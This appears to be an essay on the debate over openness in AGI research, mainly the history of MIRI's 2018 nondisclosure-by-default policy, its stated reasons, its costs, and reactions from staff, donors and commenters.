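OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange eight years later, when it was trying to have Musk's lawsuit dismissed and wanted to show that he had never expected it to open-source AGI. Its excerpt ends just before a parenthesis in the full email, where Sutskever adds that sharing everything is definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". MIRI had also found that published work attracted researchers.

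The founders seem to have planned from the start to be open for a while and to decide later when to stop, so it would be wrong to say that Alexander changed their minds. In November 2015, before his essay appeared, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in a draft answer for *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

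### Open about what?

In 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* divided openness into separate kinds. Until then, most people on both sides had treated it as a single thing that a project has or lacks. The paper was not entirely independent of the Institute's circle, since Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser, Bensinger and especially Shulman for their help, along with Legg and other founders of DeepMind.

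His main worry about openness was that it would leave competing projects closer together at the end of the race. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI works. A project with a two-year lead can wait that long and still be ahead, but a project whose rivals have the same code can't. If there are enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if making the AI safe makes it run a hundred times slower. This argument improves on Alexander's because it doesn't require anyone to be amoral, since even a careful project might skip safety work if it expects to lose otherwise.

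He was sceptical that many AIs would keep each other in check, as Hibbard and OpenAI's founders hoped. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. And if every project starts from the same open code, all the AIs may have the same flaw.

On the other side, Bostrom gave a better argument for the error objection than its supporters had. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making an AI safer or more powerful. He suggested that these two effects may not cancel out, because builders get constant feedback about whether an AI works and very little about whether it is safe. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside criticism helps more there. Outsiders may also be less selfish than insiders. He noted that the reverse might be true of an exceptionally altruistic group, but that most groups will consider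 themselves exceptionally altruistic.

Openness has a surprising effect on who wins. In a simple model, building an AGI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has each idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*),

and has all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* people who share what they find, the probability of having each idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

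For a group of ten with *ry* = 0.1, *p* is about 9.5 per cent and *q* about 63 per cent. The group's chance is then 6.6 times the lone researcher's if AGI takes only one idea, and about 13,000 times if it takes five. Small teams have almost no chance against large ones when everyone keeps secrets, but when everyone publishes, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea, even someone in a garage. So if the last step is an idea rather than a bigger computer, openness could make a monopoly by a tiny group more likely, which is the opposite of what Tyler expected. Bostrom thought that openness would usually make such a monopoly less likely.

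The Institute fitted neither of these cases, because it was a small closed team in a field where most others published. It could use their ideas while hiding its own. That is a much better position than the lone researcher's in the model, but it depends on others not adopting the same policy.

Having separated the effects, Bostrom could judge each kind of openness on its own.

| What a project shares | Bostrom's view | Which objections it answers |
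|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, but makes the final race closer | Error and credibility, at the cost of helping rivals |
| Safety methods and known risks | Good, if not too much else comes out with them | Error, for the parts that outsiders can study separately |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify the race | Credibility, and some of the objection about power |
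| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Some of the objection about power |

Of these entries, the Institute would have disputed the one on safety methods. If "do the right thing" is not a separate module, a team can't publish its method for making an AI safe without revealing much of how the AI works. Bostrom's condition about what else is revealed would then rule out publication in most of the interesting cases. It would still allow a team to publish warnings, failed approaches and general problems, and MIRI did publish work of that kind from 2013 onwards.

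Bostrom also considered the plan that OpenAI's founders had discussed in private, to start open and close later. The plan is attractive because most of what a project publishes early will have spread anyway by the time it matters. Early openness can also attract researchers and speed up science. But a project that can close whenever it likes has not promised anybody a share in the result, so its early openness does nothing to address the fear that one group will end up in control. Starting closed and opening later keeps both options available but gives up the early benefits of openness.

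A secret project can easily publish its goals without helping a careless builder, so it has little excuse for not doing so. Rivals also have less reason to rush if they believe they will share in the benefits. The Institute did fairly well by this standard, since it had published long accounts of what goals a Friendly AI should have. But how useful a statement of goals is depends on how well the public can check that the project is following it. The critic who had argued with Nesov accepted that the final stage of AGI development might justify secrecy, and asked only that the people trusted with it first show themselves to be exceptionally rational and scrupulous. The critic didn't think the Institute's staff had done so.

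In a note, Bostrom mentioned a trusted neutral party that could monitor progress at different organisations and perhaps settle disputes between them. An inspector who had seen the hidden work could confirm that it existed and look for mistakes without publishing it. The public would get some control only if the inspector could also stop the project. A secret project that accepted such an inspector would give outsiders the power Yudkowsky most feared in 2000, when he imagined a nervous board stopping the engineers just before they ran the program.

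## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy say, and how did it differ from the earlier view?

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research results would from then on "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI would usually make that decision because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who had become executive director in 2015, called this kind of research "nondisclosed-by-default" in the post announcing the policy, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

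The default matters because people often put decisions off. In early 2013, Muehlhauser wanted to decide case by case, but he didn't say what would happen to a result that nobody had reviewed. Under the 2018 policy, such a result would stay inside MIRI. Showing that a result was harmless usually wouldn't be enough to release it, because somebody also had to expect it to do some good.

Soares warned readers that he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why", and that he did not expect his reasons to persuade every rational person. His colleagues wrote parts of the post and supplied many of its ideas. The post is therefore good evidence of how MIRI explained the decision at the time, but weaker evidence that the decision was right.

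### What the policy covered

The clearest case was the search for more understandable foundations for AI, which had grown out of separate ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Modern neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. It works well, but the networks it produces are very hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that would apply as broadly and be easier to aim at a chosen goal. Its researchers were also writing software to test their intuitions about alignment, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

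Soares said MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use. But a method that applied as broadly as gradient descent and was also easy to understand would interest AI companies, which may explain why MIRI was nervous about publishing it.

The policy covered "most" results, and Soares did not say exactly which ones. A good deal of work in the older mathematical programme, Agent Foundations, stayed public. In a newsletter four days later, MIRI (2018) announced the policy alongside links to several new posts on decision theory. It also recommended *Embedded Agency*, a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a set of exercises for people who wanted to enter the field. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2018) named two forthcoming papers, one of them about tiling agents. Soares had solved the original version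 of that problem while working mainly on the new research, and he said a paper on the result would be out soon, or at least eventually.

At the same time, MIRI was trying to hire many more people, and each new engineer would be able to leak the research. MIRI (2017) had set a goal of about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and a year later its research staff had grown by two. In 2012, Muehlhauser had wanted olympiad medallists of exceptional altruism and trustworthiness. Soares told programmers that they did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny", and asked for generally capable people who thought naturally in mathematics or code and took the problem seriously. His description did not mention discretion, though MIRI may have looked for it anyway, since in 2017 it had asked for "value alignment" as well as programming ability.

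### Faraday's notebooks

Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and who may then subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 did not understand infinity much better. After Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century, an ordinary student could learn which operations on infinite quantities make sense. Soares thought people were still similarly confused when they applied words such as "optimization" to AI.

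Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from ideas in this state. Michael Faraday, who made major discoveries about electricity and magnetism, could express his intuitions only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations that any physicist could use. Soares thought that MIRI's research was at best at Faraday's stage, and that Faraday had no need to urge people to read his journal when he could wait for the equations.

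This example shows how much more easily a finished idea spreads, but it is a poor argument for keeping unfinished ones private. Faraday published his experiments in a long series of papers. Maxwell, who was forty years younger, studied them closely before he wrote any equations. If Faraday had kept his half-formed ideas to himself, Maxwell would have had much less to work from.

Soares also had some evidence from experience. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but badly misunderstood the reasons for the research, so he concluded that they were not getting much out of the papers. But he said that the people who wrote the logical induction paper had become less confused while writing it, much as Tymes had promised Yudkowsky in 2001. If a closed group wrote such papers only for its own members, it would not save the time Soares hoped to save on exposition.

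### Haste and focus

Soares wrote that "haste is essential". He thought AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe, especially if people built it by brute force and could not interpret it. The speed of recent progress in machine learning also alarmed several of his colleagues.

Soares thought that sharing ideas to bring in more people would speed up deconfusion less than it speeds up most work, because much of deconfusion had to happen in order. If each of five questions takes two years and depends on the previous answer, the research takes ten years however many people join. He also thought that most of the work motivated by worries about AGI was already aimed at outreach or at drawing people into the field. He concluded that MIRI's time was better spent on the central problems.

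Focus was a smaller consideration. Soares said that researchers do not notice how much they think about an audience until they spend a long time in a closed room with a promise that nothing will leave it. He cited start-up founders who had found secrecy very useful, and early scientific work by people who were solitary or far from their colleagues. The historical evidence is weak because we remember the isolated people who succeeded and not the many others who must have worked alone for years on a bad idea.

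MIRI did not consider focus "a major consideration on its own". Focus and the trouble of explaining unfinished ideas are reasons not to spend months polishing a paper, but they are not really reasons for secrecy, because a researcher who wants to save time can still give rough notes to anyone who asks. To justify refusing, MIRI needed an argument that sharing, or the mere prospect of it, would do harm.

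### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The familiar worry was that work on alignment might also help people build a more powerful AI. Soares didn't claim to know that it would. He described two ways successful deconfusion might turn out, with an example from mathematics for each.

Alignment research might resemble interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so small errors build up in long calculations. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by storing a lower and an upper limit in place of a single number. For instance, if a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. An engineer who uses this method knows how wrong an answer could be, but the computer has to do more work, so discovering the method wouldn't risk speeding up anyone's neural network. If alignment research was like this, Soares thought, MIRI should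 distribute it as widely as possible.

Or deconfusion might resemble probability theory. Nobody can recognise a cat in a photograph with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. But the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. If deconfusion was like this, spreading it might do more harm than good.

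Soares could not tell in advance which example was closer, so he wanted MIRI to release results slowly, with "potentially very long delays". It might take five or ten years to see what followed from an insight. In the meantime, he wrote, many ideas near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

The example of probability theory makes this look harder than he allowed. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out some of the theory's basic ideas in letters about gambling in 1654, about three centuries before anyone trained a neural network. A committee that held back their letters for ten years to see where they led would have learned nothing about image recognition, and would have delayed the theory's benefits to insurance, medicine and most of the sciences. The example supports the claim that nobody can predict the uses of a deep idea, but it also suggests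 that waiting a few years may not help.

A shorter wait could still be useful if the field moves quickly. In 2018, thousands of people were looking for ways to use ideas about how learning systems work, so someone might find a use for a new one within months. But somebody else might also discover the same idea in that time. Soares acknowledged that the chance of independent rediscovery grows with the delay, and he counted rediscovery as a drawback because two groups would have done the same work.

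### Walls in researchers' heads

MIRI's most unusual reason for the policy was psychological. According to Soares, many of its researchers, himself included, flinched away from having an insight if they had not yet thought about how it might help someone build a dangerous AI. They usually hadn't, because doing so takes a lot of effort. He thought the wide area they avoided might contain most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for.

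MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave the group, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further.

The policy extended this arrangement to most of MIRI. Soares said that under the policy, ideas would be checked for danger before MIRI released them to the world, rather than before researchers shared them with colleagues. This implies that some MIRI researchers had been vetting their ideas before mentioning them even to one another, and to that extent the policy made MIRI more open internally.

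It is plausible that the promise of confidentiality helped researchers think more freely, but the evidence is thin. Researchers reported this about their own thinking, and Soares described no controlled comparison. People at a closed retreat are also away from email and meetings, with colleagues they like, and aware that the retreat is supposed to free their minds. An ordinary retreat might have worked nearly as well. MIRI could have tested this by running some retreats with the promise of confidentiality and some without it, then having someone who didn't know which was which judge the ideas, though with so few researchers the results would have been noisy. Researchers could also feel freer to think without getting any closer to a solution.

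The benefit is also somewhat circular. Researchers who saw no danger in publishing would have had no reason to flinch, so the policy relieved MIRI of a burden created by its own beliefs. That doesn't make the policy bad, because if the beliefs were correct, MIRI could not sensibly drop them to remove the burden. But the same policy would probably do much less for a laboratory whose staff did not share those beliefs.

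### What if AGI is near?

Soares pointed out that the worry about capabilities matters less if AGI is close. If existing deep learning methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's abstract ideas would have little time to influence them, and its research would matter mostly for whatever it could do to make those systems safer.

He did not think this was a reason to publish. MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he was not comfortable with a plan "that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

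Two of Soares's reasons for secrecy are strongest under opposite assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Haste matters most if AGI is near, while the danger of helping capabilities is greatest if AGI is far off, because other people then have many years to build on an idea. Someone unsure of the date can reasonably care about both. But someone who became convinced that AGI was only a few years away would lose much of the argument from danger, and would have to defend secrecy mainly on the ground that it made research faster. Soares said it did so partly by freeing researchers from worrying about capabilities, and that worry would then be less justified.

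### Five costs

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would have more trouble attracting new researchers and judging them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would not be able to use its insights as they appeared, and would make slower progress.
- Visitors and outside scientists would see less of the work, so they could give less useful feedback on it.
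- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved their money.
- Keeping research private would have social costs and would take practical effort.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset part of the first through workshops for computer scientists, internships and summer programmes. He was not very worried about the second, for the same reason that he saw little use in sharing half-formed ideas. He thought MIRI would "probably" bear the rest in full. He still expected research to go significantly faster overall, though he gave no estimate of either the drawbacks or the benefits.

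The third cost seems the most serious, since outside critics might catch a fatal flaw in a design. Soares listed it as a loss of useful scientific feedback, alongside difficulties with hiring and fundraising. He didn't explain how a closed MIRI would replace that feedback.

He said the policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier for most of its research. Since then, money had become less of a constraint, and outreach felt less like MIRI's particular strength than it had before January 2015, when many AI researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss safety. The fundraising appeal of the same month supports what he said about money. MIRI had spent $2.1 million in 2017, expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, and had about a year and a half of reserves, so it could risk disappointing some donors.

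This explanation is retrospective, but it fits the reasons Muehlhauser gave in 2013 for turning to technical research. It fits 2012 less well, because Muehlhauser wanted to keep much of the technical agenda secret then, even though the Institute was much poorer and needed researchers at least as badly. The drawbacks of secrecy seem to have mattered most once MIRI had mathematics it could show people.

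### The reaction on LessWrong

Rob Bensinger linked to the announcement on LessWrong the same day, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). The twelve comments on the post, from eight people, were mostly friendly, and none rejected the policy outright.

Ben Pace, who wrote four of the comments, was most easily persuaded by the argument about focus, which MIRI considered a minor reason for the policy. He found that section "trivially correct". He had been thinking about the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working in isolation gave him confidence in his own judgement. Pace also called the policy a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but he accepted it because MIRI had said it was aiming only at research progress.

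The claim about walls in researchers' heads surprised him, and he asked whether others had experienced anything similar. David Manheim said that it "very much resonates". People who work on preventing biological attacks avoid discussing some of their ideas in public, because describing a defence may give an attacker the idea for the attack. Manheim thought that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses is a real burden. This gives Soares some independent support, though Manheim was describing the strain of watching what he said, and did not report that it stopped him from having ideas.

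The other comments were more critical. Donald Hobson thought that MIRI had forgotten people who were not yet researchers. If AGI was far away, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were still students. A student who read MIRI's work for five years would start research already thinking along the right lines, and could find out before then whether they had the ability. Hobson suggested posting material once MIRI understood it well enough to be confident that it was safe. If a formal paper took too long, dedicated readers would make do with "rough scraps". This answers the objection about the effort of exposition, but the researchers would still have to decide which scraps were safe.

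A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AIs with limited effects on the world. He said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. For TurnTrout, the wasted effort that Soares had described could mean several years of his career.

John Maxwell saw some value in having several alignment teams, arguing that they are unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. He compared this to a practice at NASA in which three teams write the same software independently and the final system follows the majority, on the theory that the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Secrecy keeps teams independent, but they can catch each other's mistakes only if they eventually compare their work. Maxwell thought the scheme depended on researchers being willing to set aside their egos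 and combine the best ideas.

Maxwell also thought MIRI caused unnecessary confusion by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, he wrote, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Soares may have had an answer, since part of his worry was that the first kind of optimization might produce a system that does the second. But he had admitted in the post that he was still somewhat confused about the word. Maxwell could make his suggestion only because MIRI had published that much of its thinking, so the exchange shows how nondisclosure limits feedback better than anything in Soares's list does.

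A commenter called rk asked whether it was consistent to support both MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was then working on how to align AIs built with existing methods. One could be cautious about sharing research into the foundations of intelligence, in case AGI needed such insights, but publish methods for making present-day systems safe. That seems consistent, and it is more selective than MIRI's rule because it depends on the kind of research. It would fail if a method for making existing systems safer also made them much more useful.

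### How much was new?

The Institute never had one official view on secrecy, so any comparison simplifies a little. The left-hand column draws on what Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and others at the Institute wrote between 2008 and early 2013.

| | The Institute's earlier view | MIRI's policy of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | Work that seems relevant to building AGI, including much of the Friendly AI agenda | Most results, whether or not they seem dangerous |
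| Default | No written rule; people decide case by case | Internal unless MIRI decides to release |
| Main reason | A careless builder could use the work | Faster research, and the difficulty of knowing which ideas help capabilities |
| Who builds the AGI | Ideally a Friendly AI team, at the Institute or elsewhere | Developers who receive the understanding they need |
| When results come out | No date; problems before solutions | Usually once the ideas are clear and a release would help safety |

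The worry about capabilities carried over from the earlier view. Yudkowsky's remark about a "weapon of math destruction" had made the same connection between alignment and capabilities. But Soares was much less certain. He found it "quite plausible" that the concepts MIRI wanted would also make AI more powerful, and in his short list of reasons he said only that it was "not unreasonable to be anxious" about this. MIRI thus adopted a broader form of secrecy on the basis of a weaker claim. It could do so because a policy of withholding everything by default let it act on a suspicion, without first having to recognise which ideas were dangerous.

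The need for haste was Yudkowsky's main argument for open source in 2000. By about 2013, in an exchange headed *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, someone replying for MIRI was already calling its research "a highly serial time-sensitive task", which is very close to what Soares said about deconfusion. But the claim that secrecy makes research faster looks new. Earlier defenders of secrecy, such as Nesov, mostly thought it was worth the lost progress.

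Yudkowsky had also made an earlier version of the argument from focus. In the dispute that followed his outline of timeless decision theory, he said that people working directly on Friendly AI should have a firm rule against wasting time on appearances, and he gave this as a reason for not writing academic papers. He was happy for other people to discuss the theory on a blog. Soares went much further, using a similar argument to defend keeping ideas private.

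The aim of passing understanding to other developers also predates 2018. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, which any AI project could read. At the strategy meeting of October 2013, according to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, he said that a Friendly AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement" and that another project could build it if its builders were far more concerned about safety than any he knew of. MIRI (2014) lists Dario Amodei among the participants. He was then a biophysicist at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In 2017 MIRI said explicitly that it meant to share insights and techniques with leading developers.

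MIRI's emphasis shifted from building a Friendly AI itself to developing understanding that others could use. The person who replied for MIRI in about 2013 still defined success "most obviously as actually constructing an FAI", but allowed that it would also count if somebody else used MIRI's work. This person thought it very dangerous for MIRI to stop trying to build one, because people who only lecture others seldom confront the hardest problems. In 2018, Soares described the goal as resolving enough confusion in time to "port the understanding to those who will need it", and did not present building an AGI as MIRI's job. The policy therefore differed from the old plan for a confidential Friendly AI team, which needed to keep its secrets until its machine was running, because MIRI would now have to share its research at some point for it to be useful.

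Soares was willing to share unfinished ideas early with a project that was committed to the common good, had an adequate security mindset and was keenly interested in deconfusion, if one "comes knocking". Everyone else would probably have to wait until the ideas were much clearer. But MIRI had also said in 2017 that developers could not make most kinds of AGI safe afterward without delays of several years, and that they would have to choose an approach with alignment in mind. If so, MIRI could delay sharing its understanding only while developers were still choosing an approach. That understanding might be useless to a company that had already spent ten years and many billions of dollars on gradient descent.

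## What happened under the nondisclosure policy?

Two years and a month after announcing the policy, MIRI gave up on its main private research. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it the focus of their work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly and reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

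### The project that "largely failed"

The project was to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. In December 2019, MIRI still felt that it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. It had added eight researchers in two years, and a ninth was about to join, which would bring the research team to 20. In 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, about twice what it had expected to in 2018, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

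Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. He had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI had adopted the nondisclosure policy largely to make research faster, so the slow pace is an awkward result.

The failure doesn't show that secrecy slowed the work. Most attempts to replace the dominant method in a field fail, whether or not the researchers publish. The effect of secrecy also depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, an outside expert who read about it in 2018 might have seen the flaw and saved MIRI two years, but if the problem was too hard, openness would have saved much less time. Since Soares couldn't tell which explanation was right, outsiders can hardly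 estimate how much secrecy slowed the work.

During the pandemic in 2020, many of the researchers lived and worked together in fairly rural places, and found the benefits surprisingly large. Bourgon compared the arrangement to small research retreats and said that research felt faster, with quicker feedback and more changes of direction. Most of MIRI's work was already confidential before the move, so confidentiality can't explain the improvement. This makes it more likely that the earlier closed retreats had worked partly because researchers were living and working together.

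### What MIRI released

MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the failed project. Although Soares no longer expected the project to lead to a safe AGI in time, some of its ideas might still have helped other people build an unsafe one. Some staff were also trying to rescue the research, while others left or moved to different work.

Because of MIRI's silence, other researchers might spend years on an approach that it had already tried. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls the secrecy understandable but complains that, for some areas of research, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed. A short description of the failed approaches might have been enough of a warning. It might also have helped a careless AGI developer decide what to try, but that risk seems small for an approach that 20 capable researchers could not get to work.

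MIRI published other research in 2020, though Bourgon warned that it was unrepresentative and that most of MIRI's other programmes were also nondisclosed-by-default. He picked out two pieces of theory. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is about reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers. For example, an ordinary Bayesian who believes that a coin must land heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time will never settle on the truth if the coin is fair.

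Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them by people outside MIRI. So MIRI still contributed to the public discussion of alignment, including discussion of methods that its leaders thought unlikely to work.

MIRI does not appear to have formally ended the policy, but it may have applied it loosely. One participant in an online discussion of the policy said that if everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. But confidentiality was reportedly still causing trouble some years later. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* is a dialogue about a project that Kwa worked on at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. In the discussion that followed, one reader said they had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people",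 but did not say which people.

*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) says that MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021–2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. The nondisclosure policy then mattered less, because MIRI had less research to disclose.

### Secrecy among colleagues

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021) that MIRI had become very secretive after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers worked on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them.

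She recalled that MIRI kept results from the public and also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that a serious discussion of the subject might bring AGI closer.

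All this happened before the November 2018 announcement, when MIRI was starting the research that the policy later covered, so it isn't an effect of the policy. Soares said in 2018 that one benefit of confidentiality was that researchers could share ideas with each other before checking whether they were dangerous. That is difficult if they can't ask what a colleague is doing, though MIRI may have dropped that rule by then.

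Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt she had misunderstood several conversations. He said they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. She had written, for instance, that he often spoke of a plan to create a human mind in a computer with the help of a limited AI. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI.

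In a longer reply, Soares gave a different account of how the secrecy began. As he remembered it, several researchers wanted to do closed research, and they argued at length about whether to keep results, research directions and even the lists of people on each project private. He recalled telling them something like "come to me if you're having trouble" so that they would stop arguing and get back to work.

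Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing about the rule from above, at a meeting. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result. She accepted that not everyone remembered such a rule, and she corrected her post on several other points. In both accounts, people at MIRI considered hiding who was working on what, but the accounts differ on who wanted this and whether it became a rule.

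One colleague, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, said that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own but that this did not make her account false. Another had not much enjoyed working for either organisation, but for ordinary workplace reasons unrelated to anything Taylor described. A third person had agreed at 23 to work on a non-public MIRI project. They later called this risky for one's own judgement, but thought such risks were sometimes sensible, and said MIRI had known about the danger and made some effort to reduce it.

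Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, and in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) she argued that MIRI's information policies were one of several causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed the influence of a social circle outside MIRI. He later added that the man at the centre of that circle disputed this. Taylor thought the circle's influence played only a small part. A comment thread is not enough evidence to establish what caused her illness. Taylor also wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

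Taylor's follow-up objects more generally that the secrecy rules hid the information needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. Critics had said for years that outsiders lacked this information. By her account, some of MIRI's own researchers lacked it too, though they were probably the people best able to notice that a rule was pointless.

### Was there a good reason for it?

Readers argued about whether it made sense for MIRI to keep secrets from its own staff. One called it "nuts", because the people who understood the danger needed every advantage over those who didn't, and so had to be able to talk to each other. Others answered that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need for their work, which limits the damage when someone leaks information.

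Such a rule can make each secret safer without making a leak less likely, as a variation on the earlier leak calculation shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking every year, independently of one another, and that anyone who leaks reveals everything they know. If everyone knows the same five secrets, MIRI has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a leak. If each person knows only one of the five, with four people knowing each secret, the chance of at least one leak over the decade is the same, but any particular secret has a 67 per cent chance of surviving.

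Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable. But she objected that this rule hid only who had a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AGI. She suggested letting people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. That seems clearly better, since it would have protected the same research without making people avoid ordinary conversation. A defender of the rule suggested that an organisation should set up its rules early, because it may be too late once it knows it has a dangerous secret. This is a good reason to have rules in advance, but not to prefer the stricter rule to Taylor's.

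Another reader pointed out that intelligence agencies probably have therapists employees can talk to about secret work. Someone who had done classified work replied that, in their experience, people could lose their security clearance for admitting to a mental health problem, so they had a strong reason to hide it. This makes the agencies a doubtful model for looking after staff, even if they are a good one for limiting leaks.

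### Donors who could not see the work

Soares had predicted that donors would find it harder to judge MIRI's research. An anonymous reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors already had this trouble in December 2017. MIRI had put much of its work on a technical forum that year and written fewer papers. The year looked poor if one counted only papers, but with the forum posts included, the research might have been speeding up. The reviewer worried that MIRI could end up doing a lot of valuable work that outsiders found harder and harder to judge.

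The forum posts were at least public. A year later, after MIRI announced the policy, the same reviewer, who had donated to MIRI for many years, decided not to donate again, citing the lack of disclosure.

Larger donors were more patient. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, of which Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million. According to the anonymous reviewer, Open Philanthropy had made an earlier grant of $3.75 million largely because logical induction impressed one expert. So a published result had earned MIRI some of the trust it relied on to do research that nobody outside would see. This works only for a while, because a group that stops publishing its best work eventually has no recent results to show.

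MIRI did not hold another formal fundraiser until 2025. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one commenter asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations, which had to answer such questions to get money. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called the older Agent Foundations work "a slam dunk at the time". He thought the research push of 2020–2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

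This is probably the frankest verdict on the later research from anyone at MIRI. A good bet can still lose, but a donor would need to know what MIRI was trying and why it had seemed promising to judge whether this was a good bet. Sabien could show that he was honest about the result, but outsiders had little reason to agree with him about the odds.

### Timelines that nobody could check

Critics also suspected that MIRI's forecasts rested on secrets. In 2022, Taylor published an edited transcript of a private chat in which she, another critic of MIRI and an anonymous participant discussed a very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky. Taylor thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected AGI to depend on insights and had once believed they had some. She said they kept these to themselves because of "danger", so nobody could check their work and outsiders saw "a lot of nothing".

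The anonymous participant had assumed that MIRI's leaders had private information about when AGI would arrive, but had come to believe that they were "just feeding numbers to each other". Everyone in the chat was critical of MIRI, and no one produced direct evidence of how its leaders had reached their views. Taylor warned in her introduction that it would be hard to argue for all the claims convincingly.

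The accusation is too strong if it means that MIRI gave no public reasons. Soares had publicly explained, without relying on secret information, why he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent. He argued that AI had probably come further in the previous 50 years than it still had to go. People had once cited machines' inability to recognise images or play Go as a sign that AGI was far off, but machines had since learned to do both. He also argued that sceptics could no longer point to specific technical obstacles.

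But they don't show that AGI will arrive within five or ten years. Someone who claims a much shorter timeline needs further evidence, and can't persuade anyone else with an insight they won't describe. AI's rapid progress since 2022 makes short timelines look more plausible, but it doesn't show that any hidden reasons for them were good.

Taylor had taken a remark by Soares to imply that MIRI already knew how to build a working AGI. Soares remembered saying in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature and somebody only had to put them together. He denied claiming to have found them, and she corrected her account. Because of MIRI's secrecy, a listener could reasonably wonder whether the remark was a hint, when at an ordinary university it would have been a debating point.

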